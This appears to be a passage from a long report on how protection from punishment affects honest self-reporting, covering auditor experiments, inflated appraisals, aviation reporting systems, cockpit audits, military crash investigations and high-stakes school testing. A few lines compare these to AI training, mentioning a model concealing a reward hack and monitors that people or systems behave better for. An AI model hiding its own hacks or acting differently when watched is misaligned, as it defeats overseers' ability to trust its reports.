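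One possible reason is that an open climate could hardly raise willingness much further, since the average was already 8.57 and a third of the auditors gave the maximum answer of 10. Another is that a rule about evaluations doesn't protect an auditor's reputation. Leaving out a necessary step makes her look incompetent even if her manager is understanding, and the 2014 article suggests that worry about how they will look keeps auditors from reporting conceptual errors. For auditors' own conceptual errors, the unadjusted average was lower in the open office, at 7.90 against 8.85. That difference may well be due to chance, since each group had only 25 people and the three-way interaction wasn't significant.

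In a pilot with 176 auditors from other firms, only 6.8 percent answered 10, which avoided most of the crowding at the top of the scale. Willingness to report averaged 7.01 in the open climate and 5.62 in the blame climate, a larger difference than in the main experiment. (The working paper gives a p-value below 0.001 for this difference, but the test statistic it reports, 2.40, implies about 0.01.) Gold and colleagues take the pilot as a sign that the effect of climate is robust, and they seem to be right about the overall effect. But the pattern by type of error was reversed in the pilot, where the open climate helped more with conceptual errors (a gap of 2.14 points) than with mechanical ones (0.82). The comparison isn't exact, because the pilot's cases differed in other ways too, including a second conceptual error in every version. Still, the reversal is reason enough not to rely on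 the finding that openness helps only with mechanical errors.

The experiment also can't isolate the effect of the evaluation rule, because the two offices differ in other ways that could have changed the answers. The open office coaches reviewers who miss errors, and its staff come out of difficult meetings determined to do better. In the blame office, the auditor worries about a long debriefing on how she could have been "so stupid".

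And the auditors only said what they would do. Gold, Detzen and colleagues later interviewed Dutch auditors for *Walking the Talk?*. The auditors spoke of being open about errors and learning from them, but also described defensive strategies they used for fear of repercussions. Such auditors might well say on a questionnaire that they would report an error and then keep quiet at work.

### Ratings that decide pay

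Many companies use the same appraisal to decide an employee's pay and to help her improve. Meyer, Kay and French (1981), in *Split Roles in Performance Appraisal*, a reprint of a 1965 article about General Electric, argued for discussing pay and improvement separately. *Whither Performance Appraisal*, written some twenty years after the original, supports the separation on the grounds that employees take feedback more seriously from a manager who acts as a counsellor, but most appraisal systems also make the manager a judge, which is incompatible with that role.

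The argument is mainly about whether employees can use advice, and only indirectly about honesty. Splitting the meeting is also a weak separation. If an employee tells her manager in March that she struggles with deadlines, he still remembers it when he sets her pay in June. To protect what she said, the company would need to have someone else set her pay, or limit what he may consider with a rule she has reason to trust.

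In *Background to the Debate*, Pulakos cites a finding that more than 90 percent of managers, employees and heads of human resources think their appraisal system fails to deliver the results they expected. This dissatisfaction can have many causes, and the figure doesn't show that the link to pay is one of them.

*Where All the Children Are Above Average* (Jawahar and Williams, 1997) provides more direct evidence on the ratings themselves. It is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies. Ratings given for administrative decisions, such as pay and promotion, were higher on average than ratings given only for research or employees' development. The paper reports the gap as a *standardised difference*, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of the ratings, so that readers can compare studies that used different scales.

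Suppose, for illustration, that the standardised difference is 0.3 and that ratings follow a bell curve. If 50 percent of staff would clear a certain bar with ratings given for development, 62 percent would clear it with ratings given for pay. At a higher bar, the share would rise from 10 percent to 16 percent, and at a still higher one, from 1 percent to slightly more than 2 percent. A modest shift in the average can therefore double the number of people who look exceptional, even though nobody's work has improved.

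If every manager inflated ratings by the same amount, the damage would be small, because employees would stay in the same order and the company could raise its cutoff. The damage is greater when managers differ. Suppose one manager adds 0.6 standard deviations when pay is at stake and another adds nothing, which still averages 0.3. If their teams are equally good and the cutoff is set so that 10 percent would pass without inflation, 25 percent of the first manager's staff pass and 10 percent of the second's. A promotion committee that sees only the ratings can't tell which manager was generous. Ratings on a short scale also bunch at the top, and once most people have the top rating, no adjustment can recover the differences between them.

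A manager who inflates a rating is misreporting someone else's work rather than hiding a mistake of his own, perhaps to avoid an argument or to get a good employee a raise. The person rated may have hidden nothing. In AI training, the closest parallel is a grader that scores too generously, not a model that conceals a hack. Similarly, the open climate affected what auditors would say about a colleague but not what they would say about themselves. So the adult evidence is mostly about how stakes change what people say about others. The experiment with children is the best of these for the claim that people hide their own acts when they expect punishment, and its effect depended on the appeal.

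### Honest answers and later conduct

Gold and colleagues assigned auditors to the versions of the case at random, so they can attribute the differences in willingness to report to what the auditors read about the office. The experiment didn't measure audit quality, so it can't show whether an open office produces better audits. Queen’s School of Business' *For Auditors, the Blame Game is the Losing Game* describes the work as suggesting that audit quality suffers in a blame culture, which is a reasonable guess. But a report improves an audit only if someone follows it up, and auditors who expect no consequences might check their work less carefully.

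Neither experiment could have detected that second effect. The children had already either peeked or not when the experimenter told them what would happen to peekers, and the auditors read about an error that was already in the file. Keeping the conduct fixed is useful for studying what people say about it, but it leaves untested the main way protection might do harm. Real policies are public, so people know about them when they decide how to behave. Records from aviation and hospitals come closer to testing this effect because they cover people who have worked under a policy for years.

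Suppose the experimenter had announced the policy before leaving the room, all the children had heard the moral appeal when she came back, and the lying rates in the table had stayed the same. Under the threat, if 67.5 percent of children peeked and 86 percent of those lied, about 58 of every 100 children would peek and lie about it, and 9 would peek and confess. If the promise of no punishment tempted every child to peek, a lying rate of 45 percent would mean that 45 lied and 55 confessed. The promise would still have reduced the number of hidden peeks. But someone who counted only confessions would see them rise from 9 to 55 and could easily miss that peeking had gone up by almost half.

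## Reporting systems before and after protection from punishment

On 1 December 1974, crosswinds at Washington National Airport forced the crew of TWA Flight 514 to divert to Dulles. The pilots misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at night in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain.

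The United pilots realised their mistake after landing and reported it to their airline's new internal programme. The airline warned all its other pilots, but according to NASA's paper *ASRS*, no system existed for sharing such a warning with other airlines. Accounts differ on whether the government knew about the incident. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* says United shared it only within the company, but Connell (2017), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, says the FAA had the information but no means of passing it on.

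In either case, fear of punishment did not keep the United pilots quiet. The crash is a good argument for a national reporting system, but it provides little evidence about whether such a system has to protect the people who report. Most of the evidence on that question comes from what the FAA tried before and after the crash.

From 1968 to 1971, the FAA ran a scheme for reporting near collisions. According to Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, the FAA withdrew the scheme's immunity after about a year, then ended the scheme because so few reports arrived. This before-and-after comparison rests on testimony to Congress from people who wanted to keep immunity in a later scheme, and Eisenbraun gives no counts of reports. Pilots also believed that the FAA had manipulated or left out data they had contributed, which could have discouraged them from reporting even if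 the immunity had stayed.

### The same promise from a different recipient

The FAA started its Aviation Safety Reporting Program in the spring of 1975. In a circular that May, it promised not to discipline anyone involved in a violation if one of them reported it within five days. The promise was more generous than today's rule in that one report protected everyone involved, but it did not cover accidents, crimes, reckless operations, gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

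Few people took up the offer. *Secret is safe*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, reports that the programme had received no reports after six months. Eisenbraun writes that reports rose about tenfold once NASA took over, which implies that there had been some before. According to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, the NASA system received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, or nearly 490 a month, so a tenfold rise would mean about 50 a month before. The two accounts differ on how many reports came in before NASA took over, but both describe a large increase.

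The FAA's form helps explain the distrust. It went to the agency's headquarters, asked for a name and signature, and had a box to tick for anonymity "to the extent permitted by law". The FAA could also suspend the licence of the person reporting. The Air Line Pilots Association told the FAA that the system would not work if the agency received the reports itself.

NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, began collecting the reports in April 1976. The waiver of discipline barely changed, so it can't explain the jump in reporting. This is the best evidence in the American case that a promise of immunity does little if reporters don't trust whoever receives their reports. It also fits Crémer's point that a promise can be easier to believe when the party making it knows less.

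NASA's independence was only one possible cause of the rise. The FAA also persuaded the main organisations of pilots and controllers to recommend the system to their members, after agreeing to remove airline names and aircraft makes from the database. A new scheme also takes time to become known. The records can't show how much each of these contributed.

NASA gave reporters confidentiality rather than anonymity. Its analysts knew who had sent a report until they removed the name, so they could telephone to ask what had happened, which would have been impossible with an unnamed report. In 1979 they wanted to call back about 16 percent of reporters and reached about 70 percent of those, so they obtained more detail on roughly one report in nine.

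### The dispute of 1979

The waiver soon annoyed the FAA's enforcement staff. They had 45 days after an incident to ask NASA whether anyone had reported it. If someone had, the staff had to drop the case against everyone involved unless one of the exclusions applied. A controller's report could therefore protect a pilot who hadn't filed one.

In March 1979, Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, proposed ending the waiver while keeping reports confidential. Pilots would have kept only use immunity, so the FAA could have punished any violation it discovered in some other way.

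Bond told Congress that the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, and that immunity had blocked another 116. If those two figures cover all the cases, immunity blocked about 26 percent of them. He also said that one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have come close to a violation.

John Burton, who chaired the congressional subcommittee that oversaw the FAA, disputed how much of this was due to immunity. He found that in about 28 percent of the halted cases the FAA had not asked NASA in time, and that another 40 percent involved deficiencies in the FAA's equipment or procedures. If he was describing the same 116 cases, that leaves about 37 that immunity could explain.

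The managers of the NASA system examined about 3,300 queries that the FAA had sent in 1978 and found that only 175 matched a report. In 21 of those 175, the waiver did not apply, and FAA staff had apparently dropped the case by mistake. These numbers are compatible with Bond's because he counted only airline pilots, while the managers counted everyone the FAA had asked about.

Eisenbraun also cites a finding that only about 3 percent of reports concerned enforcement matters, and concludes that the other 97 percent did not involve violations. The 3 percent seems to come from dividing the 175 matches by the roughly 5,500 reports received each year. If so, it counts only incidents that the FAA had already noticed, and omits every violation that the agency would never have discovered without a report. Many years later, AOPA estimated that about 42 percent of reports did not involve infractions,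 so many more reports may have involved violations than Eisenbraun's figure suggests.

Supporters of the waiver added that none of the abuses had involved an accident, injury or death. But the waiver never covered accidents, so a count of its abuses was unlikely to include a crash.

The dispute also showed how easily people misunderstand use immunity. The president of the pilots' union protested that nobody would describe an incident in detail "and then have the FAA build a case against him". Bond's proposal would not have allowed that, because NASA would still have kept the reports from the FAA. But $s$ in the reporting inequality is the sanction the reporter expects, and a pilot who misunderstands the rule expects the wrong sanction. The FAA still has to repeat that reports are protected, and *FAA Stresses Legal Protection of Voluntary Reporting Programs* (Gilbert, 2023) covered one such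 restatement in September 2023.

Under pressure from Congress and the aviation groups, Bond accepted a compromise that took effect in July 1979. It kept the waiver, but only for the person who had filed a report, and only if the FAA had not previously found that person in violation. It also let the FAA finish its investigation and record a finding. In return, the ban on using reports for enforcement became a federal regulation instead of a promise in a circular.

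In *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, written while he directed the NASA system, Reynard judged that the broader waiver would eventually have led to the end of both the waiver and the reporting system. He thought a system could conceivably succeed without any waiver, but not without use immunity. His opinion deserves some weight because he ran the system for years, although he had no version without a waiver to compare it with.

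The number of reports rose in the long run. The system had been receiving more than 5,000 a year before the 1979 change, and *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) gives a figure of 32,000 a year by the late 1990s. But the change may have pushed the count up, because each crew member now needed to file a report to be protected, where one report had previously protected the whole crew. If two pilots and a controller all filed where one had filed before, the total would rise by 50 percent even if people reported only half as many incidents.

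### What happens to a report today

Under the FAA's present rule, the pilot who climbed past her assigned altitude has ten days to send NASA an account. NASA first checks whether it concerns a crime or an accident. It sends accounts of crimes to the Department of Justice and accounts of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, and it sends both kinds to the FAA, all with the pilot's name attached.

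Her report concerns neither, so NASA date-stamps the strip with her name on it and returns it to her. She should keep it, because NASA doesn't retain a copy and she may later have to prove that she filed in time.

If an inspector finds the climb in radar data six weeks later, he may not use the pilot's report or anything derived from it, but the FAA may still record a finding against her. It waives the fine or suspension if she produces the strip, the violation was inadvertent and does not show that she lacks the competence or qualifications to fly, and the FAA has not found her in violation during the previous five years.

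The finding therefore still matters after the FAA waives the penalty. If she makes another mistake three years later, she can report it safely, but she can't get that penalty waived too. Only findings count towards the five years, so she loses nothing by filing often.

The ten days run from when the pilot learned, or should have learned, of the violation. Under the older wording they ran from the violation itself, so pilots who hadn't noticed their mistake could miss the deadline. AOPA describes inspectors calling several weeks after a flight, when it was officially too late to file, although many officials gave the pilot the protection anyway.

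The word "inadvertent" has been harder to interpret. According to Rotor & Wing International, the leading interpretation for many years came from *Ferguson v. NTSB*, a 1982 appeals court decision. In the court's example, someone who turns suddenly and knocks over a cup of coffee has acted inadvertently, but someone who puts the cup on the very edge of a table has made a choice, even if he didn't mean it to spill. By this reasoning, a pilot who misreads an instruction has acted inadvertently, but one who knows she is unsure of it and carries on without checking may not have.

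The waiver is worth most to people who expect the FAA to catch them. In the earlier example, with a 5 percent chance of detection and a sanction of 100, filing removes an expected loss of 5. A pilot whose mistake happened in front of a controller might put the chance at 50 percent, so filing removes an expected loss of 50. The waiver therefore most encourages reports of violations the FAA would probably have discovered anyway. Bond objected to this when he complained that violators escaped punishment for offences committed in full public view. Such reports can still be useful, since radar records that an aircraft climbed too high but not why the pilot thought she was allowed to.

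A pilot whose mistake nobody saw gains little from the waiver. To report it, she needs to trust that reporting won't expose her and have some other reason to bother. Reynard thought reporters had to see results, and NASA sends each of them a thank-you letter and the latest safety bulletin with the returned strip.

### When the employer also has to promise

Airlines later built a different kind of reporting programme. In an Aviation Safety Action Program, an employee reports to her own company, and her name is still on the report when people in authority see it. Corporate Compliance Insights describes a review committee with one member each from the FAA, the employer and usually the union. If they all accept the report, the FAA generally takes no action and the committee works out a remedy. If they reject it, she could face enforcement.

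The advantage of this weaker separation is that the committee knows who made the mistake and can send her for retraining, which NASA cannot do. The FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* (2021) dates these programmes to 1997 and counts 767 of them across 262 operators, covering mechanics, flight attendants and dispatchers as well as pilots.

But a pilot in such a programme also needs a promise from her employer, because the FAA's promise not to suspend her licence does not stop the airline from dismissing her. Disputes over employer discipline interrupted several programmes, even though the FAA's protection had not changed. The programme at American Airlines lapsed in October 2008 because the company and the pilots' union could not agree on how far it should limit discipline. Programmes at Delta and its subsidiary Comair lapsed in the same period.

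These lapses are barely visible in the national figures. NASA's system, which also receives copies of many airline reports, received 50,405 reports in 2008 and 48,986 in 2009, a fall of just under 3 percent. The lapses may have contributed to the fall, but airlines also flew less during the recession. Pilots who no longer trusted their company's programme could still report directly to NASA, so the total could have held steady even if airlines were learning much less about their own operations.

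### What a rise in reports can mean

The number of reports is roughly the number of incidents multiplied by the share that people report, so a 20 percent rise in reports could come from more incidents or from people reporting a larger share of them.

Very large changes in the number of reports are easier to interpret. Denmark changed its law in 2001 to give air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment when they reported their own mistakes. Nørbjerg's 2003 paper on the reform, *The creation of an aviation safety reporting culture in Danish air traffic control*, recorded about 15 reports in the year before the new system and more than 900 in the year after. The number of mistakes is very unlikely to have risen sixtyfold in a year. If the number and kind of reportable incidents stayed the same, controllers had previously reported fewer than 2 percent of them.

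The Danish count is the clearest evidence here that people had been withholding information, but immunity may not explain the whole increase. The new system was also compulsory, so a controller could be punished for failing to report an incident. In the inequality, the reform lowered $s$ and also gave her a reason to fear $S$. Kaplow and Shavell's theory predicts more reports from either change. Some of the new reports probably described events that people had considered too minor to report before. The protection did not cover accidents, sabotage or negligence caused by drink or drugs, and a controller had to report within 72 hours to qualify.

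The American figures vary for reasons unrelated to pilots' candour. The number of reports NASA received fell 39 percent, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. It had doubled between 2007 and 2016, perhaps partly because more airlines were forwarding reports from their own programmes.

Alerts have not increased in proportion to reports. In its first quarter, the NASA system issued 130 alert bulletins from 1,464 reports, or one for every 11. From 2007 to 2016 it issued 2,100 alerts from about 691,000 reports, or one for every 330. NASA may have become stricter about issuing alerts, and many recent reports describe the same event or a known hazard. Even so, anyone who judged the system by its number of reports would greatly overestimate how much more it was finding.

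Recorded errors can also rise with candour, which can mislead managers. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a 1996 study of medication errors in eight hospital units, Amy Edmondson expected units with better leadership and teamwork to make fewer errors. The better-led units had more recorded errors, probably because their nurses were more willing to talk about mistakes. A second researcher, who did not know the error rates, observed the units and judged how open they were. The more open units tended to have more recorded errors.

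With only eight units, Edmondson could not rule out other differences, such as sicker patients on some wards. She also did not test a formal rule against punishment. The units differed in how managers behaved when something went wrong, a difference closer to the one between the open and blame climates that Gold and colleagues described to their auditors. Even so, a hospital that ranked its units by recorded errors and penalised those with the most could easily have punished the best-led units and taught them to record less.

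An independent count of incidents would make it much easier to tell whether a rise in reports comes from greater candour or from more incidents. Suppose flight recorders show 200 badly flown approaches in a year and pilots report 20 of them. If pilots report 40 the year after a policy change, the share they report has doubled if there were still 200 such approaches, but is unchanged if there were 400. Many airlines already collect such data, and the Department of Transportation has barred the FAA from using data from approved programmes to punish an airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Observers in the cockpit can provide a similar check.

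### From reports to accidents

Reporting is meant to prevent accidents, and sometimes the connection is easy to follow. Eisenbraun describes a pilot who was flying by sight near Las Vegas on a moonless night when the controller cleared him to descend to 3,500 feet. Worried about the terrain, he had to ask at least three times before he learned that the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. NASA had already received a similar report, so it alerted the FAA, which changed the procedure. TWA's pilots had needed a similar warning in 1974. This pilot may not have needed immunity, however, since his complaint was mainly about the instructions he had received.

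By Connell's figures, 887 of the 2,100 alerts issued from 2007 to 2016 brought a reply. In 21 percent of the replies, the recipient had acted because of the alert, and in another 12 percent it had started to. Together, these account for about 290 alerts, or 14 percent of all those issued, though some recipients may have acted without replying. Another 21 percent of the replies disputed the facts, which is unsurprising because the system doesn't investigate most of what it receives.

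It is much harder to tell whether all this reduced the number of crashes. The FAA says voluntary reporting contributed significantly to the American safety record, but it sponsors the programmes, and cockpit warning systems, navigation and training all improved over the same decades. There was also no comparable group of American pilots without protection.

Accidents are also too rare to be a sensitive test. If a country had four serious accidents a year and a new reporting law cut the rate to two, we would expect 20 accidents in the five years before the law and 10 in the five years after. Chance alone could produce a difference of about 11 in either direction, so even halving the rate might not show up clearly in ten years of records. A country as small as Denmark would need far more years of data.

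### Protection or amnesty

Protection could also cause accidents if it made people careless, and that effect would be just as hard to detect. Bond's worry came up again in 2009, when the Transportation Department's inspector general audited the airline programmes in *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action Program*. The auditors concluded that vague guidance had led to inconsistent use and potential abuse, and they wanted the FAA to exclude accidents and define more clearly which violations it would not forgive. They also criticised the FAA for failing to analyse the reports effectively for national trends. This criticism is at least as serious, because forgiving a violation is hard to justify if nobody learns from it.

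The audit is better evidence of poor administration than of careless flying. Neither the audit nor Bond's figures show how the same pilots behaved with and without protection. Even with immunity, pilots have reason to fly carefully because they are on board. The worry that immunity encourages carelessness is more plausible for violations that rarely put the pilot in danger, such as skipping paperwork.

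The usual answer to the amnesty objection is *just culture*, an approach that protects honest mistakes but not recklessness or deliberate violations. The name came into common use in the 1990s, largely through the work of the psychologist James Reason, but the FAA had made much the same distinction in its 1975 circular. These exclusions should discourage few reports of ordinary mistakes, as long as people can tell in advance whether they are protected.

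Reporters often can't tell in advance whether they will be protected. The reporter in the earlier example will report only if she expects a sanction below 6. Suppose honest mistakes carry no penalty, but she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a committee will call hers reckless and impose the full sanction of 100. Her expected sanction is 10, so she stays silent, even if the committee would have protected her.

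The two American systems handle this risk differently. In the NASA system, a pilot who acted deliberately loses the waiver, but the FAA still can't use her report, so filing it leaves her no worse off. The exceptions are reports of crimes and accidents, and other investigators will probably look into an accident whether she files or not. In an airline programme, the committee reads a named report before deciding whether to accept it. A vague definition of recklessness therefore does more harm there, which is a good reason for the clearer exclusions the inspector general recommended.

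## Audits whose findings may not reach pay, promotion or discipline

A pilot can report only the mistakes she noticed, and she decides which of those to mention. An observer sitting behind her can record the mistakes she missed or would have left out, but the pilot may fly differently because she knows she is being watched. Some audits try to solve this by promising that nothing the auditor records will affect the people observed. These audits resemble a monitor in AI training more closely than voluntary reports do, because the person observed doesn't write the record.

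### An observer in the cockpit

In 1994, managers at Delta Air Lines wanted to know whether crews used what they had learned in a new course on crew resource management, which teaches pilots to share work and check one another. *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)* (Klinect, Murray and colleagues, 2003) reports that the airline's only evidence came from simulator training and *line checks*, which are ordinary flights on which an examiner grades the crew. Many managers thought these were good at exposing weak skills but poor at showing how crews normally worked together. Delta and the University of Texas therefore put observers in the cockpit's spare seat on more than 450 flights. They told pilots that the observations were not checks, and all the data went straight to the university.

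This grew into the Line Operations Safety Audit, or LOSA. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, endorsed the method in 1999. ICAO's *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA)* (2002) sets out the rules. An observer asks the crew for permission to watch and, if they refuse, finds another flight without asking why. She records the difficulties they face, the errors they make and how they handle both, but does not record names, flight numbers or dates. Under the *no-jeopardy* rule, the airline may not discipline anyone for what she sees.

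The FAA's *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006) also advises observers to keep quiet during the flight unless they think it is in serious and immediate danger.

Managers and the pilots' union sign an agreement not to use the observations for discipline, and the LOSA Collaborative, a private organisation that runs audits for airlines, refuses to work without one. Each side lists the observers it would accept, and the airline invites only people on both lists. The observation form has no names on it, but an airline that wanted to break the agreement could still work out who was flying from an observer's schedule. Klinect and colleagues therefore want only the observer and the data analysts to know who made a particular observation.

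The promise seems to have held. ICAO counted more than 6,000 observations by the University of Texas and reported no case of an airline using one to discipline a pilot. Klinect and colleagues knew of none in more than 2,200 LOSA flights. The larger total may include audits from before the method took its present form. Both counts come from people who organise or promote the audits, and they might not hear about an informal reprimand from a chief pilot. But a union would have good reason to publicise a breach, and ICAO expects that a single breach would probably end pilots' acceptance of the audit at that airline for good.

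### What crews do when nobody is grading them

ICAO gives results from one airline that adopted the method early. Between 1996 and 1998, observers recorded errors on 74 percent of 100 flight segments, with an average of two errors per segment. About 85 percent of the errors had no consequences. When the audits began, crews were detecting and correcting only 15 percent of their errors. If 85 percent of errors were also harmless at that point, about 70 percent were harmless without being corrected. Pilots can't report errors they never noticed, so even a fully trusted reporting system would miss many of these.

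ICAO and the FAA claim that graded flights give a misleading picture. ICAO calls line checks poor indicators of normal operations. The FAA says pilots' shortcuts rarely appear in a line check because crews fly it "by the book", and warns of "angel" performance if pilots think managers are spying on them. The LOSA Collaborative's *What makes LOSA different from other observational methods?* gives the same reason for excluding proficiency checks. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes the organisers of an audit at IranAir, who said line checks put pilots under great pressure to fake their abilities.

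All of these sources run, sponsor or promote the audits, and none reports how many errors the same crews made on graded check flights and on ordinary flights. The claim that crews make fewer errors when graded is plausible, but this evidence doesn't show whether they make 10 percent fewer or 90 percent fewer. An airline could find out fairly simply by having the same observers fill in the same form on both kinds of flight.

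A line check can also accurately measure whether a captain knows how to follow a procedure. If he completes every checklist in front of an examiner but skips one the following week, more training in how to use it probably won't help. The airline needs to know how crews perform both with and without an examiner to tell whether they can't follow a procedure or don't want to.

The audit probably adds most by recording deliberate rule-breaking. Pilots can easily stop breaking rules for an afternoon when an examiner is present, and the FAA's waiver for pilots who report themselves covers only inadvertent violations. LOSA observers record wilful deviations as a separate category of error, and the no-jeopardy rule covers these too. According to *Intentionally Noncompliant* (Werfelman, 2013), crews who deliberately broke procedures were two to three times as likely to make other, unintentional errors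 or to mishandle a threat to the flight. The figure comes from an archive of more than 20,000 observations from over 70 airlines. Breaking one rule may not cause the other errors, since a late departure in bad weather could produce both.

Even without a penalty, some crews will behave better because they are being observed, so the audit probably underestimates how often they make errors. Refusals could add to the underestimate, though probably not by much, because Klinect and colleagues report few of them. For example, if 5 percent of crews refused and all of them would have skipped a checklist, while 20 percent of the others skipped one, the audit would find a rate of 20 percent when the true rate was 24. Klinect and colleagues recommend suspending the audit if many crews refuse, because the refusals suggest that pilots don't trust it.

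Flight recorders can check the observers' findings because they also cover flights that nobody audits. At ICAO's example airline, 34.2 percent of approaches in 1996 failed to meet the airline's criteria for a stabilised approach, which roughly means that the aircraft is on the right path at the right speed well before landing. The airline changed its procedures and training, and by 1998 the figure was 13.1 percent, even though the second audit used stricter criteria. The airline's flight data showed a similar decline, so crews had not simply learned to behave well for observers.

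The airline's other improvements have no such confirmation. Checklist errors fell from 25 percent to 15 percent, and the share of errors that crews caught rose from 15 percent to 55 percent. If each audit covered about half of the 100 segments and the checklist figures are shares of segments, chance alone could explain the fall in checklist errors. The fall in unstabilised approaches is harder to attribute to chance, even with samples that small.

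### Two investigations of the same crash

LOSA can promise anonymity because usually nothing has gone badly wrong. After a military aircraft crashes, everyone knows who flew and maintained it, and people may have died. The armed forces want frank answers quickly to prevent another crash, but they may also want to punish someone. The Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011) deals with this by separating the safety investigation from the legal one.

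Suppose a jet crashes because a bolt came loose. A mechanic tells a safety investigator, who has promised her confidentiality, that she was in a hurry and never checked the bolt. The safety board can use her account to recommend that a second person inspect that bolt. Commanders may not use it, or anything derived from it, to discipline her. They also may not use it to decide whether she committed misconduct, or show it to a board that is evaluating her.

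Legal investigators work separately and collect evidence that commanders can use for discipline and lawsuits. They may examine the bolt, the maintenance records and the raw data from the flight recorder. If these show that the mechanic skipped the check, she can still be disciplined. Nobody who conducts the safety investigation may conduct the legal one, and full-time safety staff may not sit on the legal board. This closely resembles use immunity, but using separate people means that no legal investigator has to disregard what she told the safety investigators.

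The investigator must promise confidentiality explicitly and document the promise, and may offer it only where a witness would otherwise not cooperate fully. The promise covers only what the mechanic tells the safety investigator, so if she repeats the same words to the legal investigator, that second statement has no protection. In a joint investigation with a foreign military, American investigators may not promise confidentiality unless every other country would give the American material similar protection.

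An exception for crime makes the promise less certain. If safety investigators find that a crime helped cause the crash, they have to stop, preserve the evidence and notify the authorities. A witness may not know whether what she did was a crime, so she faces some of the same uncertainty as a pilot who can't tell whether a committee will call her mistake reckless.

Kirtland Air Force Base says in a summary of the rules that all mishap investigation reports are exempt from disclosure outside the Department of Defense's safety community. The department protects less than that. Investigators pass on factual material that isn't privileged, and the department can release a report's findings once a safety centre has removed the identifying details. In 1979, the president of the pilots' union underestimated the protection the FAA was offering his members. A witness who relied on Kirtland's summary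 could instead overestimate her protection and say more than she would have if she had understood the rule.

Most of the pressure on the barrier has come from people seeking evidence for lawsuits. In *Machin v. Zuckert* (1963), a man injured in an Air Force crash sought the Air Force's investigation report for his suit against a manufacturer. A federal appeals court protected witnesses' confidential statements and conclusions based on them, but not the mechanics' factual findings about the parts they had examined. In *United States v. Weber Aircraft* (1984), an Air Force pilot injured while ejecting was suing the makers of his ejection equipment. The manufacturers used the Freedom of Information Act to request the confidential statements, including one from the airman who had looked after the pilot's parachute. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that they could not use the act to get around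 the protection recognised in *Machin*.

Protected material is harder to withhold from a criminal trial because the defendant has a right to a fair one. If a judge reads it in private and decides that due process requires disclosing part of it, the military may release that part for limited use in the trial. Senior members of the congressional armed services committees can also ask for a briefing, but they may not make the privileged information public.

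The Mobility Forum's *The DoD Safety Privilege* justifies the restrictions mainly by their value to national security, since fewer crashes leave more aircraft and crews ready to fight. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether witnesses say more under the promise. The best test would compare what the same witness told the two investigations, but the promise keeps one statement secret. The courts accepted the military's reasoning without that comparison. The reasoning is sensible and fits what happened when NASA took over pilots' reports, but the privilege has no public record of results comparable to the approach data from LOSA.

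### A test with no consequences for schools

Schools provide much better numbers. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal programme, tests a sample of American students in reading, mathematics and other subjects. Each student answers only part of the test and gets no score. Federal law now forbids using the results to reward or punish students, teachers or schools. The assessment is close to a pure held-out measure, although state politicians care how their state compares with others.

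Kentucky introduced a very different test in the early 1990s. The state gave money to schools whose scores rose enough and could intervene in schools whose scores fell. In *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (1998), Koretz and Barron compared Kentucky's gains on this test with its gains on the National Assessment. From 1992 to 1994, fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on the state test and hardly changed on the national one. From 1992 to 1996, mathematics scores on the state test rose by about 0.6 standard deviations in fourth grade and 0.5 in eighth grade, but they rose by less than 0.2 in both grades on the national test.

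If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.6 standard deviations moves an average student from the 50th percentile of the original group to about the 73rd, while a gain of 0.2 moves her only to the 58th. A parent who saw only the state's results would have thought Kentucky's schools had improved at an extraordinary rate.

Klein, Hamilton and colleagues found a similar discrepancy in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (2000). Texas rated schools partly by their students' scores on a state test, which students also had to pass to graduate. In some comparisons, scores on that test rose several times as much as scores on the National Assessment. The gap between white students and students of colour was shrinking quickly on the state test, but on the national test it was larger and growing slightly. Attaching stakes to the state test may therefore have misled Texas about which students were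 learning, as well as how much.

Coaching is the obvious explanation. Teachers can spend more time on the topics and question formats they expect on the test and less on the rest of the subject, so scores rise faster than knowledge. Some teachers may also cheat, but coaching alone can inflate scores. In Kentucky, some of the early gains could also have come from students and teachers getting used to a new kind of test.

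A more charitable explanation, that students really did learn what the state wanted them to learn and the national test covered other things, probably accounts for only part of the gap. If Kentucky's gain of 0.6 in fourth-grade mathematics were entirely real but limited to topics on the state test, those topics would have to make up less than a third of the national test for the national gain to stay below 0.2. That is hard to believe of two tests of fourth-grade mathematics, especially as Kentucky had drawn on the national framework when designing its test. The explanation is even less plausible for reading, where the national gain was about zero.

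Students may also not try hard on a test that doesn't count. That would lower their scores, but it wouldn't reduce the gain unless they tried even less in later years. Kentucky rewarded and penalized schools, so fourth-graders had little personal reason to try harder on either test, although their teachers may have encouraged them more on one than the other.

High stakes seem to have inflated the state scores, as they do performance ratings, so the scores were a misleading measure of what the states most wanted to know, whether schools were getting better. The national test could reveal the inflation because it had no consequences for schools. But even a test without consequences can be distorted. Kentucky excluded a larger share of sampled students with disabilities from the national reading test in 1998 than in 1994, and critics argued that this explained some of the state's apparent progress.

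### Companies that report their own pollution

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses a weaker form of protection. Since 1995, its audit policy has reduced fines for companies that find violations themselves, disclose them promptly and fix them. Under the 2000 version, a company generally has 21 days to disclose a violation and 60 days to correct it. If the company meets the other conditions, the EPA waives the whole punitive part of the fine for violations found through a systematic audit or compliance programme, and 75 percent of that part for violations found some other way. Repeat violations and those that caused serious harm don't qualify.

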